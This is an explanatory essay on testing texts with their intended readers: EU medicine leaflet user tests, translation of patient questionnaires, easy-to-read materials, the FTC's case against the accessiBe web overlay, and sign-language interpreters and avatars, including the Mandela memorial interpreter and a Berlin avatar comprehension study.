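Reader testing means trying a text on members of its intended audience before release and measuring what they find and understand. In the experiments with doctors and Spanish-speaking neighbours, nobody asked readers what they had understood from a translation. European law has required a form of reader testing for medicine leaflets since 2005. Companies that run clinical trials use another form for the questionnaires patients fill in, and people with intellectual disabilities check simplified texts written for them.

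### Ten readers and fifteen questions

Medicines sold in the European Union normally come with a leaflet for the patient. Under Article 59(3) of Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines, the company must consult the kinds of patients the drug is meant for, and the leaflet must reflect their answers, to ensure that it is "legible, clear and easy to use". The company sends the results to the regulator when it applies to sell the drug.

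The law does not prescribe a method. The European Commission's readability guideline of 2009, which the Kosovo medicines agency AKPPM (2025) has republished, accepts any method if the outcome ensures that patients can find the important information, understand it and act on it. Sherwood, in *User test*, a set of slides from Sweden's Medical Products Agency, describes a common choice, known as the Australian model. Two or three people try out the questions in a pilot. At least two rounds of ten people follow, and each person answers about 15 questions aloud. The target is that 90 percent find the right passage and 90 percent of those understand it:

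0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

so 81 percent of readers should both find and understand the information. The company revises the leaflet after each round.

Readers can answer a badly worded test question without understanding the leaflet. Sherwood's slides include a leaflet for an imaginary sore throat medicine, which warns readers to take "special care" if the sore throat has lasted more than five days. If the tester asks, "Should you take special care after five days?", a reader can match the words and say yes. Sherwood therefore advises against yes-or-no questions and recommends using words that are not in the leaflet. A better question would be, "Your throat has hurt for a week. What would you do before taking this, and why?" Many readers would probably get stuck, because "take special care" does not tell them what to do. The company could change the sentence to "Talk to a doctor first" and ask the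 next ten people.

Those ten are the only people who test the new sentence. If the target applies to each question, at least nine of them must succeed, since eight out of ten is just short of 81 percent. Suppose 30 percent of all patients would still get the new sentence wrong. The chance that it passes anyway is

10 × 0.7<sup>9</sup> × 0.3 + 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.15

or about one in seven. A round of ten therefore catches most bad sentences but cannot guarantee a good leaflet.

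The company recruits the readers, writes the questions and decides what to change. One lead regulator assesses the company's report, and the readers have no vote on whether the leaflet is released. Sherwood tells assessors to check whether the questions cover the key messages and whether the company gave reasons for ignoring a reader's comment. *Lesbarkeitsprüfungen von Packungsbeilagen*, published in the German journal *pharmind* in 2008, analysed test reports and found that the choice of questions and the scoring of answers were especially problematic. It also found that companies frequently tested mock-ups that hardly matched the printed leaflet. The sample was not representative, so it is unclear how common these faults were overall.

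Still, the company has a strong reason to take the test seriously, because a regulator can refuse to authorise a drug over its leaflet, and losing a drug launch costs far more than refunding a translation. Sherwood lists excuses that assessors should not accept, such as that the doctor explains everything or that the product has been on the market for years. Sherwood also warns that people who have not complained are not necessarily satisfied, as Minnesota's health officials discovered with their Hmong post.

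### One tested language out of about 25

A leaflet for a drug authorised across the whole EU appears in about 25 languages. The Commission's guideline normally requires the company to consult patients in only one of them. In the procedures that cover several countries, regulators agree only the English text during the scientific assessment. The company is then responsible for "faithful" translations, in consultation with the member states and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The guideline warns companies that strictly literal translation can produce unnatural phrases that patients struggle to understand, but it does not normally require them to check for this.

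Sometimes readers have not tested any version of a leaflet in full. A company may argue that its leaflet is close enough to one that has already passed, which regulators call bridging. HMA, the network of national medicines regulators, lists recommendations for bridging on its page *Consultation with target patient groups*. Sherwood is sceptical of leaflets that rely on three or more earlier tests, because the tested sections still have to fit together.

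The one-language rule is based on the assumption that if a leaflet works in English, a faithful Estonian translation will work too. This is reasonable for section order and layout, but much less so for wording, because the English may use an everyday word where the Estonian translator picks a medical one. Estonian patients have some protection that the clinic's Somali patients lack, since Estonia's regulator can read the leaflet and a large company is likely to have Estonian-speaking staff. They can compare the translation with the English, but they know far more about medicines than most patients do.

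Tests also indirectly benefit patients in other countries. According to Espinasse's slides for the EMA on how patients review leaflets, the agency regularly updates its standard leaflet template using feedback, including experience from user tests. The template exists in every official language of the region, so an improvement can reach readers who took no part in a test. These improvements don't help a patient in Tallinn who reads only Somali, because the law requires leaflets only in the languages each country specifies.

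The new EU medicines law seems to leave the consultation rule unchanged. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a network for research on children's medicines, reports that Directive 2026/2649 enters into force on 23 December 2026 and that most provisions apply from December 2028. A February compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) kept the rule word for word, along with the duty to send the results to the regulator. It set no minimum number of languages for testing, but it required the Commission to publish guidance on the legibility of leaflets. The Commission could use that guidance to ask for tests in more languages without a new law.

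The compromise text would let countries allow companies to publish the leaflet only electronically, provided that patients can have a free printed copy on request. The electronic version would include the information in English as well as the national language, so a patient who reads some English could compare the two.

### What a question means to the person answering it

Drug companies also need translations of questionnaires that ask trial patients about pain, tiredness or daily life. In 2005 a task force of ISPOR, an international society for health economics and outcomes research, published principles for translating them. The procedure includes cognitive debriefing, in which an interviewer asks patients what each question means to them.

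Suppose an English questionnaire for cancer patients includes the question "How much have the side effects of your treatment bothered you?", with answers from "not at all" to "very much". A company wants to use the questionnaire in Mexico. The question and the results below are invented, but the steps follow ISPOR's principles.

1. Two translators work separately. One writes "¿Cuánto le han molestado los efectos secundarios de su tratamiento?" The other writes "¿Cuánto le han preocupado los efectos adversos de su tratamiento?"
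2. The team reconciles the two versions. *Preocupado* means "worried", which would change the question, and *efectos adversos* sounds technical. The team keeps the first version.
3. A translator who has not seen the original translates the Spanish back into English and arrives at exactly the original wording.
4. The team compares the two English texts and finds nothing to correct. It also compares the item with versions in other languages, to make sure that all of them ask about the same thing.
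5. An interviewer asks six Mexican patients to answer the question and explain it in their own words. Four talk about nausea and hair loss. The other two think *secundarios* means "less important". One of them vomits every day but answers "a little", because she regards vomiting as a main effect.
6. The team changes the phrase to *efectos no deseados*, "unwanted effects", and tries it on more patients.

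*Efectos secundarios* is the standard Spanish term, so a competent translator would have no reason to object to it. Back-translation would also miss the problem, for much the same reason that it missed *alta* in the surgical leaflet. The error appears only when a patient explains her answer. A score would be less useful here than in a leaflet test because the question has no correct answer, and an interviewer who did not know about the vomiting would have no reason to doubt the reply "a little".

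The drug company has its own reason to pay for these interviews, because a mistranslation harms it as well as the patient, unlike in the clinic's case. If a mistranslation leads Mexican patients to understate their side effects, the company can no longer safely combine their answers with those from other countries. Regulators may also ask how it translated the questionnaire.

Research supports some of the steps better than others. In 2015 Jonathan Epstein and colleagues produced French versions of a health education questionnaire with and without back-translation and an expert committee. The committee improved the translation, while back-translation added little. These results are a reason to spend less on back-translation, but they do not show how much patient interviews add to the work of a good committee.

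### Simplified texts and the people who check them

Easy-to-read text is a simplified version for people with intellectual disabilities, usually in the same language as the original. In 2009 Inclusion Europe, an association of people with intellectual disabilities and their families, published European standards for it. The standards call for short sentences, explanations of difficult words, and the involvement of people with intellectual disabilities in making the text. To use the association's easy-to-read logo, a publisher must have at least one person with an intellectual disability check the text.

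In an invented example, a council writes to tell someone that it has reduced their housing benefit. The first easy-to-read draft includes the sentences "You can appeal. You have 28 days." Five people with intellectual disabilities read it with a facilitator, who asks them what they would do next. Two do not know the word "appeal", and a third thinks the council is raising money for charity. The writer changes the text to "You can tell us that our decision is wrong. You have 28 days to do this." All five now understand it.

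But the original letter also said that people whose payments had already stopped had only 14 days. The writer left that out to keep the text short. Nobody on the panel could have noticed, because the new text seemed clear and complete to them. An official who knows the rules could spot the omission quickly.

The clinic cannot judge whether its Somali leaflet is correct or easy enough to understand. The council can read both versions of its letter, so it can check whether the simplified one is correct. But it is much worse at judging whether that version is easy enough, because its staff have known for years what an appeal is.

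Checking sessions can also give false reassurance. Some people with intellectual disabilities tend to say yes to questions from someone in authority, so "What would you do now?" is a better question than "Is this clear?" Regular checkers become good at suggesting improvements but less like someone reading a council letter for the first time. A 2016 review by Rebekah Joy Sutherland and Tom Isherwood found mixed evidence on whether easy-to-read versions improve understanding, so a publisher should not assume that readers will understand a text because it follows the writing rules.

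### Errors that readers reveal and experts miss

Experts can overlook how hard a short instruction is for patients to follow. In 2006 Terry Davis, Michael Wolf and colleagues asked 395 English-speaking patients to explain the instructions on five American prescription labels. Among patients with low literacy, 71 percent could correctly repeat one of these instructions, "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", but only 35 percent could show how many tablets to take in a day.

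A pharmacist reviewing that label would find no mistake in it, and a tester who only asked patients to repeat the instruction would have missed half of the problem. This is good evidence for testing what people do with a text, although it concerns English labels rather than translations.

Stanley Presser and Johnny Blair compared ways of checking survey questionnaires in 1994 and found that panels of experts identified more problems than interviews with respondents did. But an expert can list anything that might confuse somebody, while an interview shows what did confuse a particular person. A long list from experts is useful for a first revision, but the buyer cannot tell from it which of the remaining problems will affect patients.

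Compulsory testing of medicine leaflets has had modest results. Years after the rule took effect, the European Commission concluded that leaflets often used overly complex language, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. It found that elderly people and those with low literacy were at a particular disadvantage. Testing may still have helped, since untested leaflets might have been worse, but the findings suggest that a leaflet can pass a test with twenty volunteers and still be hard to read.

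### Small panels, the missing original and the cost

The size of a panel limits what it can find. If a share *q* of readers would misunderstand a sentence, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen readers does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The columns below roughly match the minimum for the easy-to-read logo, a small set of questionnaire interviews (ISPOR suggests five to eight), one round of leaflet testing, and two rounds of leaflet testing.

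| Readers who would misunderstand | 1 reader | 5 readers | 10 readers | 20 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |

Five readers are enough to find most of the common problems, but they will usually miss a problem that affects one patient in fifty, even a dangerous one. Real panels probably find fewer problems than the table suggests, because volunteers tend to read better than people who avoid reading. A panel can also leave out a whole group. For example, six patients from Mexico City cannot show how people in rural Guatemala would understand *efectos secundarios*.

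Readers do not need to see the English original if the person questioning them has it and has written down the expected answers. If readers of the Spanish surgical leaflet were asked how long to avoid aspirin, they would answer "two days", and a tester who expected "two weeks" would see at once that something was wrong. The method can also catch omissions. If the tester asks which painkillers to avoid and no reader can find any named, she knows to look for a missing sentence.

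A tester would need a follow-up question to catch the mistranslation *alta*, which means discharge from hospital. A reader asked what she should report to the nurse might say *alta*, and a careless tester would write down "discharge" and mark the answer correct. If the tester asks what that would look like at home, the reader will describe being sent home from hospital, not a leaking wound.

This method only works for facts the tester asks about. Fifteen questions leave most of a long leaflet untested, so a bilingual reviewer still has to compare the rest with the original. The EU procedure also applies the method only in the language whose text the company has studied most closely, where a translation error is least likely. Five interviews in each of the other 24 languages would mean 120 more. A drug company could afford them, but would have to complete them between approval and sale.

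The clinic could afford a small test too. Paying five Somali-speaking patients 20 euros each and a bilingual interviewer 40 euros an hour for five hours would cost 300 euros, though these rates are guesses. That is a lot next to the 400 euros the careful translator asked for, but it comes to 60 cents a patient if five hundred people receive the leaflet. Finding the patients and correcting the text might take two weeks, during which the clinic would have either no Somali leaflet or only an untested one marked as provisional.

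Discharge instructions written for one patient who leaves this afternoon cannot be tested this way, but the nurse can still test them on that patient. Many hospitals already use a method called teach-back, in which a patient explains in her own words what she will do at home. With an interpreter on the telephone and the translated page in the patient's hand, the nurse could ask which medicine she will take tonight, how much of it, and what would make her call. The nurse knows the right answers, so she could spot a bad translation or a misunderstanding and correct it before the patient left.

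## accessiBe: automated web accessibility sold to owners who could not test it

A website owner can test a site's accessibility by asking a blind person to buy something on it and noting where she gets stuck. In 2019 accessiBe, a young Israeli company, began advertising software that seemed to make this unnecessary. The company promised that a small site would meet the international accessibility standard within 48 hours, without human work, for $490 a year. Owners could see that the software was running on their site, but most had no way of knowing what it did for blind visitors.

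### What the owner sees and what the visitor hears

A screen reader is a program that converts what is on a screen into speech. Blind people press keys to jump between a page's headings, menus and main content, as *Detecting Deceptive Dark-Pattern Web Advertisements for Blind Screen-Reader Users* explains, and seldom listen to the whole page from the top. The program relies on the page's code to find these parts. It also needs a label in the code for a button that shows only a picture of a shopping cart, and a written description, or alt text, for every informative image.

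The World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which turn such needs into testable criteria. One criterion requires that everything on a page work from the keyboard, without a mouse. Another requires alt text that gives the same information as the image. The criteria come in three levels, A, AA and AAA. Most laws and policies use AA, which a site reaches only if it meets every applicable criterion at levels A and AA.

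An overlay changes a page in the visitor's browser without changing the site's existing code. To install it, the owner adds one line of code, which loads the overlay whenever someone opens the page. Perkins Access, an accessibility consultancy, describes two types: toolbars for adjusting text size or colours, and hidden software that looks for missing labels and alt text and fills them in. accessiBe's product, accessWidget, combined the two. The company said the toolbar covered about 30 percent of WCAG's requirements and the hidden AI software covered the other 70 percent.

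A sighted owner can try the toolbar in a minute, but it is the part of the product that a screen reader user needs least, since larger letters don't help someone who cannot see them. The web team at Carleton University in Canada considered buying an overlay. In the team's account, the writer recalls being "wowed" by the features at first. The team became doubtful only in 2021, when one speaker after another at an accessibility conference warned against overlays.

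The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, later collected examples of what the hidden part had missed or got wrong. The first two columns below come from its 2025 *Complaint*.

| What the owner sees | What the screen reader speaks | What a blind visitor can tell |
|---|---|---|
| A down payment of 20% in a mortgage calculator | "Text" | That something is missing, but not what |
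| A five-star rating | A "previous" button | That pressing it does not go back |
| A photograph of a sweater for sale | A file name of random letters and digits | That the label is useless |
| A photograph of a filet mignon | "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" | Nothing, unless the text beside it names the dish |

In the first three cases, the visitor notices the problem at once, as readers of FEMA's notices did. The mortgage calculator looks finished to its owner, but a blind visitor cannot tell which number she is about to change. The label for the steak resembles the fluent mistranslations in the hospital studies because it reads well but describes a different picture.

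The owner could test the site with a screen reader, and at least one good one is free, so he is better placed than a clinic trying to check a Somali leaflet. But a sighted beginner finds almost any site confusing by ear, and would have trouble telling a fault in the page from his own lack of practice.

### Buying protection from lawsuits

Many owners bought an overlay for legal reasons. American courts hear thousands of claims that an inaccessible website violates the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), and defending even one is expensive for a small shop. In October 2020, accessiBe answered "Absolutely!" on its home page to the question of whether its product protected customers from lawsuits, according to a legal footnote reproduced in *#accessiBe Will Get You Sued* (Roselli, 2020), a blog post that Roselli kept updating. accessiBe also gave customers a "Litigation Support Package" to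 help them prove compliance, and advertised an accessibility statement and certifications on its home page.

To see why this could be worth more to an owner than access, suppose he believes he has a 5 percent chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost him $20,000. Complete protection is then worth

0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000

a year, about twice the price of the overlay, even if it never brings him a blind customer. These numbers are invented, but any owner who fears a lawsuit more than he values the extra sales will reason in a similar way.

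He is also unlikely to discover that the protection doesn't work. If his risk of a lawsuit stays at 5 percent a year with the overlay, he has a 95 percent chance of avoiding one for a year and an 86 percent chance (0.95<sup>3</sup>) of avoiding one for three years, and he may well credit the overlay. Testing the site with blind users would tell him more, but it would probably produce a list of faults he would have to pay to repair.

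Customers with overlays were still sued. In 2021 more than 400 companies with an overlay or similar widget faced accessibility lawsuits, according to a *New York Times* article that appeared in the North Bay Business Journal as *For blind internet users, business website accessibility fixes can be worse than the flaws*. Lainey Feingold, a lawyer who has represented blind people since 1995, puts the figure at more than 1,000 for 2024 and 119 for May 2025 in *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (2025). Her figures come from UsableNet, which itself sells accessibility services.

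These numbers disprove "Absolutely!", but they do not show that overlays attract lawsuits. accessiBe alone says more than 100,000 websites use its product, so a thousand cases a year across all vendors may involve only a small share of the sites with overlays. To find out whether overlays raise or lower the risk, someone would have to compare similar sites with and without them.

The certificate was also a poor signal to anyone else, because accessible and inaccessible sites could each get it for $490.

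### Blind users complained early and in public

Blind web users and accessibility specialists spoke out, whereas patients who receive a bad leaflet often stay silent. Adrian Roselli, an accessibility consultant, published his blog post in June 2020. In May 2021 the deafblind lawyer Haben Girma released a video warning against accessiBe and four competitors. Girma (2021) argued that AI was nowhere near good enough to rely on for all accessibility needs. By then more than 400 specialists and supporters had signed an open letter against overlays, and it had over 700 signatures by the end of the year.

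The National Federation of the Blind, the largest organisation of blind Americans, had accepted accessiBe as a sponsor of its 2021 convention, but the board cancelled the sponsorship on 22 June after members who had dealt with the company objected. The federation's *National Convention Sponsorship Statement Regarding accessiBe* (2021) accused the company of "scornfully" dismissing blind people's concerns and of failing to accept that screen reader users know what is accessible. In July the convention passed a resolution (National Federation of the Blind, 2021) that condemned accessiBe's business practices, rejected the claim that one line of code could achieve WCAG compliance, and criticised the company for playing down the need for human testers.

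Patrick Perdue, a blind radio enthusiast in New York, used to shop easily on Ham Radio Outlet's website. He told the *New York Times* in 2022 that after the store installed accessiBe, his screen reader could no longer find the checkout and shopping cart buttons, and he lost the search box and the headings he used to get around the site. A sighted owner would still have seen the buttons in their usual places.

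Such complaints reached accessiBe. The FTC alleges that from at least December 2021, the company tracked a website that documented false claims about overlays while monitoring negative social media. The complaints were less likely to reach shop owners choosing a product, because accessiBe was paying to influence what they would find.

### Reviews that accessiBe had paid for

An owner who wanted independent evidence might have found a favourable review on Webdesigner Depot, a site for web professionals, in September 2020. According to the FTC, accessiBe had paid $1,900 for the review and approved it before publication. Four annual subscriptions would have more than covered the payment. After readers objected, the site added a small-print note at the end saying it had published the piece "in partnership with" accessiBe.

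accessiBe paid $850 for a similar article on UX Planet, a design site, and asked some publishers to remove or leave out the word "sponsored". It also hired a marketing company to produce more such reviews and to move criticism further down Google's search results. For an owner who could not test the product, outside opinion was the best information available. The company bought some of that opinion and made the rest harder to find.

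### The FTC's case and the order

The FTC notified accessiBe of its investigation in November 2022. According to Feingold, the FTC had received at least one complaint from Girma. A proposed settlement followed in January 2025 and the final order on 21 April, almost five years after Roselli's post and nearly four after the Federation cancelled the sponsorship.

One of accessiBe's video advertisements offered compliance with WCAG and the ADA "in 48 hours for only $490 per year". Others claimed that the software would rescan the site every 24 hours and repair whatever the owner had added. The FTC countered these claims with manual tests of sites that used accessWidget, in fields such as banking, medicine and restaurants. Whole image galleries had no alt text, some search boxes trapped keyboard users, and some forms did not warn screen reader users that they had skipped a required field.

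The FTC's examples disprove the claim that the product made *any* website compliant, but the FTC does not say how many sites it tested or what share of them failed. A more damaging allegation is that accessiBe's own staff found errors on nearly all the sites they tested manually. If that is true, the company had the information that its customers lacked.

accessWidget also did nothing for PDF files, videos or pages on other companies' domains, unless the owner bought extra services or the other company used the product too. A blind diner might get through a restaurant's own pages and then be unable to use the booking form, which another firm ran. Where accessiBe mentioned these limits at all, it did so in its terms of service, in blog posts and on minor pages.

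The main terms of the FTC's *Decision and Order* are:

- accessiBe pays $1 million, which the FTC may use for refunds to people who bought accessWidget.
- The company may not claim that an automated product can make any website WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant, without reliable evidence. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, by methods their profession accepts.
- It must not present paid reviews as independent, and must clearly disclose its connections with anyone who endorses its products.
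- It must tell customers before they pay that the product does not repair pages on other domains that don't use it.
- It must keep any tests and complaints that contradict its advertising, for five years after the advertising last appears.

The order lasts 20 years, and in January 2025 the FTC put the maximum civil penalty at $51,744 for each violation.

The $1 million payment was small. Roselli, in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, cites reports of $51.3 million in revenue for 2024, which makes the payment about one week's revenue. Divided among 100,000 customers, it would come to $10 each. He argues that other vendors could treat that amount as a cost of doing business. Some commenters on the proposed order also asked for more, while the National Federation of the Blind supported the order. The FTC (2025) replied that the order as a whole gave comprehensive relief, and left it unchanged.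 The threat of penalties for repeating the claims probably deters accessiBe more than the payment does, but that threat does not apply to its competitors.

The FTC's action protects the buyer. Samuel Levine, then its head of consumer protection, said in explaining the case that companies seeking help with WCAG "must be able to trust" what vendors advertise. Refunds would go to site owners. Perdue, who could not find the checkout button, gets nothing because he is not an accessiBe customer, and the order does not require the software to work for him. accessiBe may sell a product that fails blind visitors as long as it describes the product honestly. Blind people gain only if better-informed site owners buy something that works better.

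### The company's answer

accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the settlement, but it disputes them elsewhere. accessiBe's *FTC Settlement Statement* attributes them largely to outdated information from 2019 to 2022 and flawed testing methods. In accessiBe's *Our response to the FTC settlement*, a page for business partners, the company adds that it and outside experts could not reproduce many of the alleged errors. That may be true, since both the software and the customers' sites have changed. It does not explain the errors that, according to the FTC, the company's own testers had found.

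The company also says, correctly, that the FTC never challenged its ability to make sites comply with the ADA. This proves little, because other agencies enforce the ADA, as Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak noted when they voted for the settlement.

accessiBe claims that no customer has ever lost a court case because accessWidget failed to support the site's accessibility, and that a federal court cited the product among its reasons for dismissing ADA claims. But a shop can pay a settlement, or spend thousands of dollars on a lawyer before a judge dismisses the claim, without losing a court case. Owners who bought the product to avoid those costs would then have little reason to feel protected.

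### Why a clean automated check is not enough

An owner who distrusted the vendor could run an automated checker, many of which are free, to scan a page for WCAG violations. A checker can detect grey text that doesn't stand out enough from a white background, or an image with no alt text. It is much less reliable at determining whether "brown bread" correctly describes a photograph, or whether the keyboard moves through a form in a sensible order.

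WebAIM (2019), an accessibility group at Utah State University, estimated that software could detect only around 25 percent of possible WCAG failures. If a page has 20 failures and a checker can detect 5 of them, an overlay that repairs those 5 gives the page a perfect score from the checker while 15 failures remain.

In *Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays*, Hartman and Gorichanaz (2025) built two websites with known errors and installed three overlays on them. The sites did better on automated tests with the overlays, but tests with a keyboard and a screen reader showed that major errors remained. An owner who relied on the automated tests would have concluded that the overlay was worth the money.

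Newer checkers find more violations. *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing* (Van de Hoef et al.) cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found 88 percent of the violations researchers had planted, while Google's free checker Lighthouse found 24 percent. The prompts were written for the criteria under test, so the model might do worse on an unfamiliar site. In another study, a language model reported faults that did not exist. Even so, an owner can now get a much better second opinion than in 2020, and current models are probably better still.

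Even a site that meets every criterion can be hard to use. *Inaccessible and Deceptive* cites research showing that blind users meet many problems that the official standards do not cover. For instance, people struggle to find information on a page whose content keeps changing while they listen. A check against WCAG, whether by a person or by software, will not find all such problems, so someone also has to test the site by trying to do what its customers do, such as buy a sweater.

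### Overlays and image descriptions since the order

Recent tests suggest that overlays still fall well short of their advertising. *Future Imperfect?* (Hartman and Gorichanaz, 2026) tested three AI overlays on several devices and found numerous severe errors on pages that the overlays had reported as "100% compliant". The test sites were artificial, so the results are better evidence of which kinds of error overlays leave behind than of how often real visitors encounter them.

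Users' verdicts on overlays are mostly negative. Tlamelo Makati and two colleagues surveyed and interviewed blind and low-vision people, and *Accessibility overlays can make websites less accessible* (2024), from the University of Washington research centre CREATE, summarises the results. Of 34 people who rated how well overlays worked, 16 chose "not at all effective" and 3 "very effective". Some respondents valued the larger text and better contrast, but 42 percent had stopped using sites with overlays, most often because the site had become less accessible. A shop that loses customers this way can see that they have stopped coming, but not why. Customers of a utility company cannot leave so easily. The sample was small and may have attracted people with strong opinions.

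The argument for overlays is that manual work cannot reach enough sites. David Moradi, the chief executive of the vendor AudioEye, said in 2022 that automation was the only way to fix millions of websites. Roselli, a critic of the industry, agreed that there were too few trained specialists. In 2026 WebAIM found an average of 56.1 detectable errors per page on a million popular home pages, up from 51 a year earlier. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that 95.9 percent of those pages had at least one detectable WCAG failure, compared with 97.8 percent in 2019. But a shortage of specialists justifies an overlay only if it leaves the page no worse than before, and Perdue could no longer use his shop after the overlay was added.

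AI has helped most with image descriptions. Hartman and Gorichanaz found that overlays did best at supplying alt text and correcting form labels, although with substantial drawbacks. A rough description of a sweater is better than a file name, but the right description depends on what the picture is for. A shopper wants to know the sweater's cut and colour, while someone reading a news story may need to know who is wearing it. A fluent description can leave out the detail a user needs, and a user who cannot see the picture cannot check the description against it.

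Better image descriptions may also do little for the tasks that matter most, such as finding the checkout in an online shop. When Facebook introduced automatic photo descriptions in 2016, Mark Riccobono, the president of the National Federation of the Blind, told HuffPost that knowing what was in a photo did not determine whether a blind person could bank online or buy groceries.

accessiBe itself now sells more than automation. By mid-2026 its page for partners offered manual audits and testing by people with disabilities, as services that "go where automation can't". It still advertised that accessWidget supports ADA compliance and WCAG conformance, a more cautious claim than a guarantee for any website.

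Other developers are building AI for blind users rather than for site owners. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) presents AskEase, an assistant that guides a screen reader user through a program step by step and leaves the program unchanged. Such a tool cannot add a keyboard control that the developer left out. But the user chooses it herself, so she will know whether it got her to the checkout and can stop using it if it did not.

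## Sign language avatars bought by hearing organisations

A shop owner who doubts his accessibility overlay can install a free screen reader and listen. A hearing official who pays for signing at an event or on a website sees hands moving and has no comparable way to check what they mean. Several companies now sell such officials avatars, computer-generated figures that sign a text without a human signer. The problem is older than the software, because hearing organisations also struggle to judge human interpreters. (Deaf with a capital D refers to people who belong to a signing community.)

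### The interpreter at Nelson Mandela's memorial

On 10 December 2013, Thamsanqa Jantjie stood beside Barack Obama, Jacob Zuma and other leaders in a Johannesburg stadium and appeared to interpret their speeches into South African Sign Language. Deaf viewers saw at once that his gestures meant nothing. Nilsson and Labaki (2013), writing for Human Rights Watch, quote a tweet from Wilma Newhoudt-Druchen, a deaf member of parliament: "He cannot sign. Please get him off." The Limping Chicken (2013), a British deaf news site, collected other tweets, including one from a Cape Town sign language trainer who wanted someone to ask him to step down.

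Jantjie stayed on stage for four hours. The New Daily's *‘He was flapping his arms around’* (2013) reported that the public broadcaster showed its own interpreter in a corner of the screen, and that the two interpreters' signing did not match. This was the only clue hearing viewers had, and those who knew no sign language could not tell which interpreter was right.

The governing party, the African National Congress (ANC), had probably received a warning the year before. According to DNA India's *Nelson Mandela's funeral*, a deaf spectator had filmed Jantjie interpreting a speech by Zuma, and the Deaf Federation of South Africa sent the party a formal complaint. An ANC spokesman said there had never been any complaints, but Newhoudt-Druchen, an ANC politician and the federation's vice-chair, said the federation had sent a report in 2012 and received no answer. "When a deaf person complains,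 nobody listens," she said. The chairman of an institute for the deaf also told reporters about earlier complaints. Jantjie later said that he had schizophrenia and had hallucinated during the service. That may be true, but it would not explain the 2012 complaint.

It is still unclear who in the government approved Jantjie. The ANC confirmed that it had used him for years but said that the state had organised the memorial, according to DispatchLIVE (2013). In Mail & Guardian's *Mandela memorial interpreter* (2013), a deputy minister could not say who had hired him or whether officials had followed procurement rules. She blamed his employer, SA Interpreters, which did not appear in the company register and whose owners, she said, had vanished. Three days later, Mail & Guardian's *Bogus interpreter employed by ANC-owned company* (2013) relayed a newspaper report that the firm belonged to an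 ANC official, Bantubahle Xozwa. Xozwa said that Jantjie worked there as an administrator, was "not an interpreter" and had worked at the memorial in a personal capacity. Xozwa and his wife, who also worked for the party, resigned that month, according to Fox News' *Officials tied to bogus sign language interpreter at Mandela memorial quit*.

Even an official who knew no sign language had reasons to be suspicious. The firm charged 850 rand a day, while most experts charged over 1,200 rand an hour, according to Nicolson's *The Memorial Signer*. Four hours at the usual rate would have cost more than five times as much. The federation's interpreter said that nobody could verify Jantjie's work reference, according to Sowetan's *Deaf interpreter’s reference company ‘does not exist’* (2013). One phone call to the bodies that coordinate interpreters would probably have been enough to check him,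 and the federation said in a statement quoted by The Journal that the organisers should have contacted them.

The deputy minister defended the government by saying that Jantjie was meant to interpret only for the stadium audience, and that television viewers had other interpreters. This defence is weak because deaf people in the stadium would have had no other interpreter to watch.

### How software turns a text into signing

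Sign languages have their own grammar, and word-for-word signing of English loses much of it. To say "The nurse gave the child the tablets" in British Sign Language (BSL), a signer can assign the nurse and the child to different points in the space in front of her, then move the sign for "give" from the nurse's point to the child's to show who gave and who received. Raised eyebrows mark "Have you taken your tablets?" as a question. With a neutral face, the same signs could mean "You have taken your tablets." Signers also silently form spoken words with their lips, which is called mouthing, to distinguish signs that look the same on the hands.

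Many avatar systems first turn the text into glosses, which are written labels for signs, and then turn each gloss into movement. For the nurse's sentence, the glosses might be NURSE, CHILD, TABLET, GIVE. The label GIVE does not include a direction unless the developers add one, so the avatar may make the sign in its standard form, moving away from its own body. A viewer could then think the avatar is the one giving the tablets. The second step can lose more meaning if the animation leaves out eyebrow and lip movements or blurs two similar hand shapes.

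In Sixth Tone's *The Promise and Pitfalls of China's AI Sign Language Interpreters* (2025), a Deaf professor who has tested the leading Chinese avatars says they did well when a sentence had a similar word order in spoken Chinese and in signing. They had trouble with "fish are swimming in water", because a signer shows the fish and the water at the same time, while glosses (written labels for signs) come one after another.

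Newer systems such as *SignGPT* (2026) do without glosses. That removes one source of error but makes the system more dependent on recorded signing, and RNID's *AI and British Sign Language* warns that signed languages lack the large amounts of data that accurate AI needs. (RNID is a British charity for deaf people.)

### Train announcements in Berlin

*Evaluation of a Sign Language Avatar on Comprehensibility, User Experience & Acceptability* (Wasserroth, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of an avatar's message people understood. The nine participants came from a Deaf cultural centre in Berlin. All were highly proficient in German Sign Language, and one was a hearing interpreter. They watched the avatar through a headset that made it appear in the room. It signed train announcements, such as that a train from Mainz would arrive on track 18b instead of 18a. Participants could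 move and resize the avatar in only one of the two versions they tried.

After each sentence, participants signed what they had understood, and professional interpreters put their answers into spoken German. The researchers divided each announcement into its smallest meaningful parts, such as a time, a place or a direction, and counted how many appeared in the answers. On average, participants understood less than half. Being able to adjust the avatar made no clear difference.

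Most of the errors had identifiable causes.

| What the avatar signed | What viewers understood | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hannover | "Blue" | The hands make the same sign for both, and the avatar had no mouthing |
| PLAN | Often "technical" | No mouthing |
| 13 | Sometimes "3" | Similar hand shapes |
| The start of an announcement | Often nothing | Viewers were still looking at the menu |

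Viewers understood the times and most of the places fairly well, but an announcement is useful only if they understand all the important parts. If viewers had an even chance of understanding each of four parts, independently, only about one in sixteen would understand all four.

The study was small and came mainly from a bachelor's thesis, and the researchers did not test the comprehension scores statistically. The headset caused some of the failures, and nobody measured how much the same people would have understood from a human signer in the same headset. Still, some participants squinted and leaned towards the avatar, which they did not do when talking to the interpreter. The announcements were animations prepared in advance, so any errors from automatic translation would add to the failures found here.

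### What the newer tests measure

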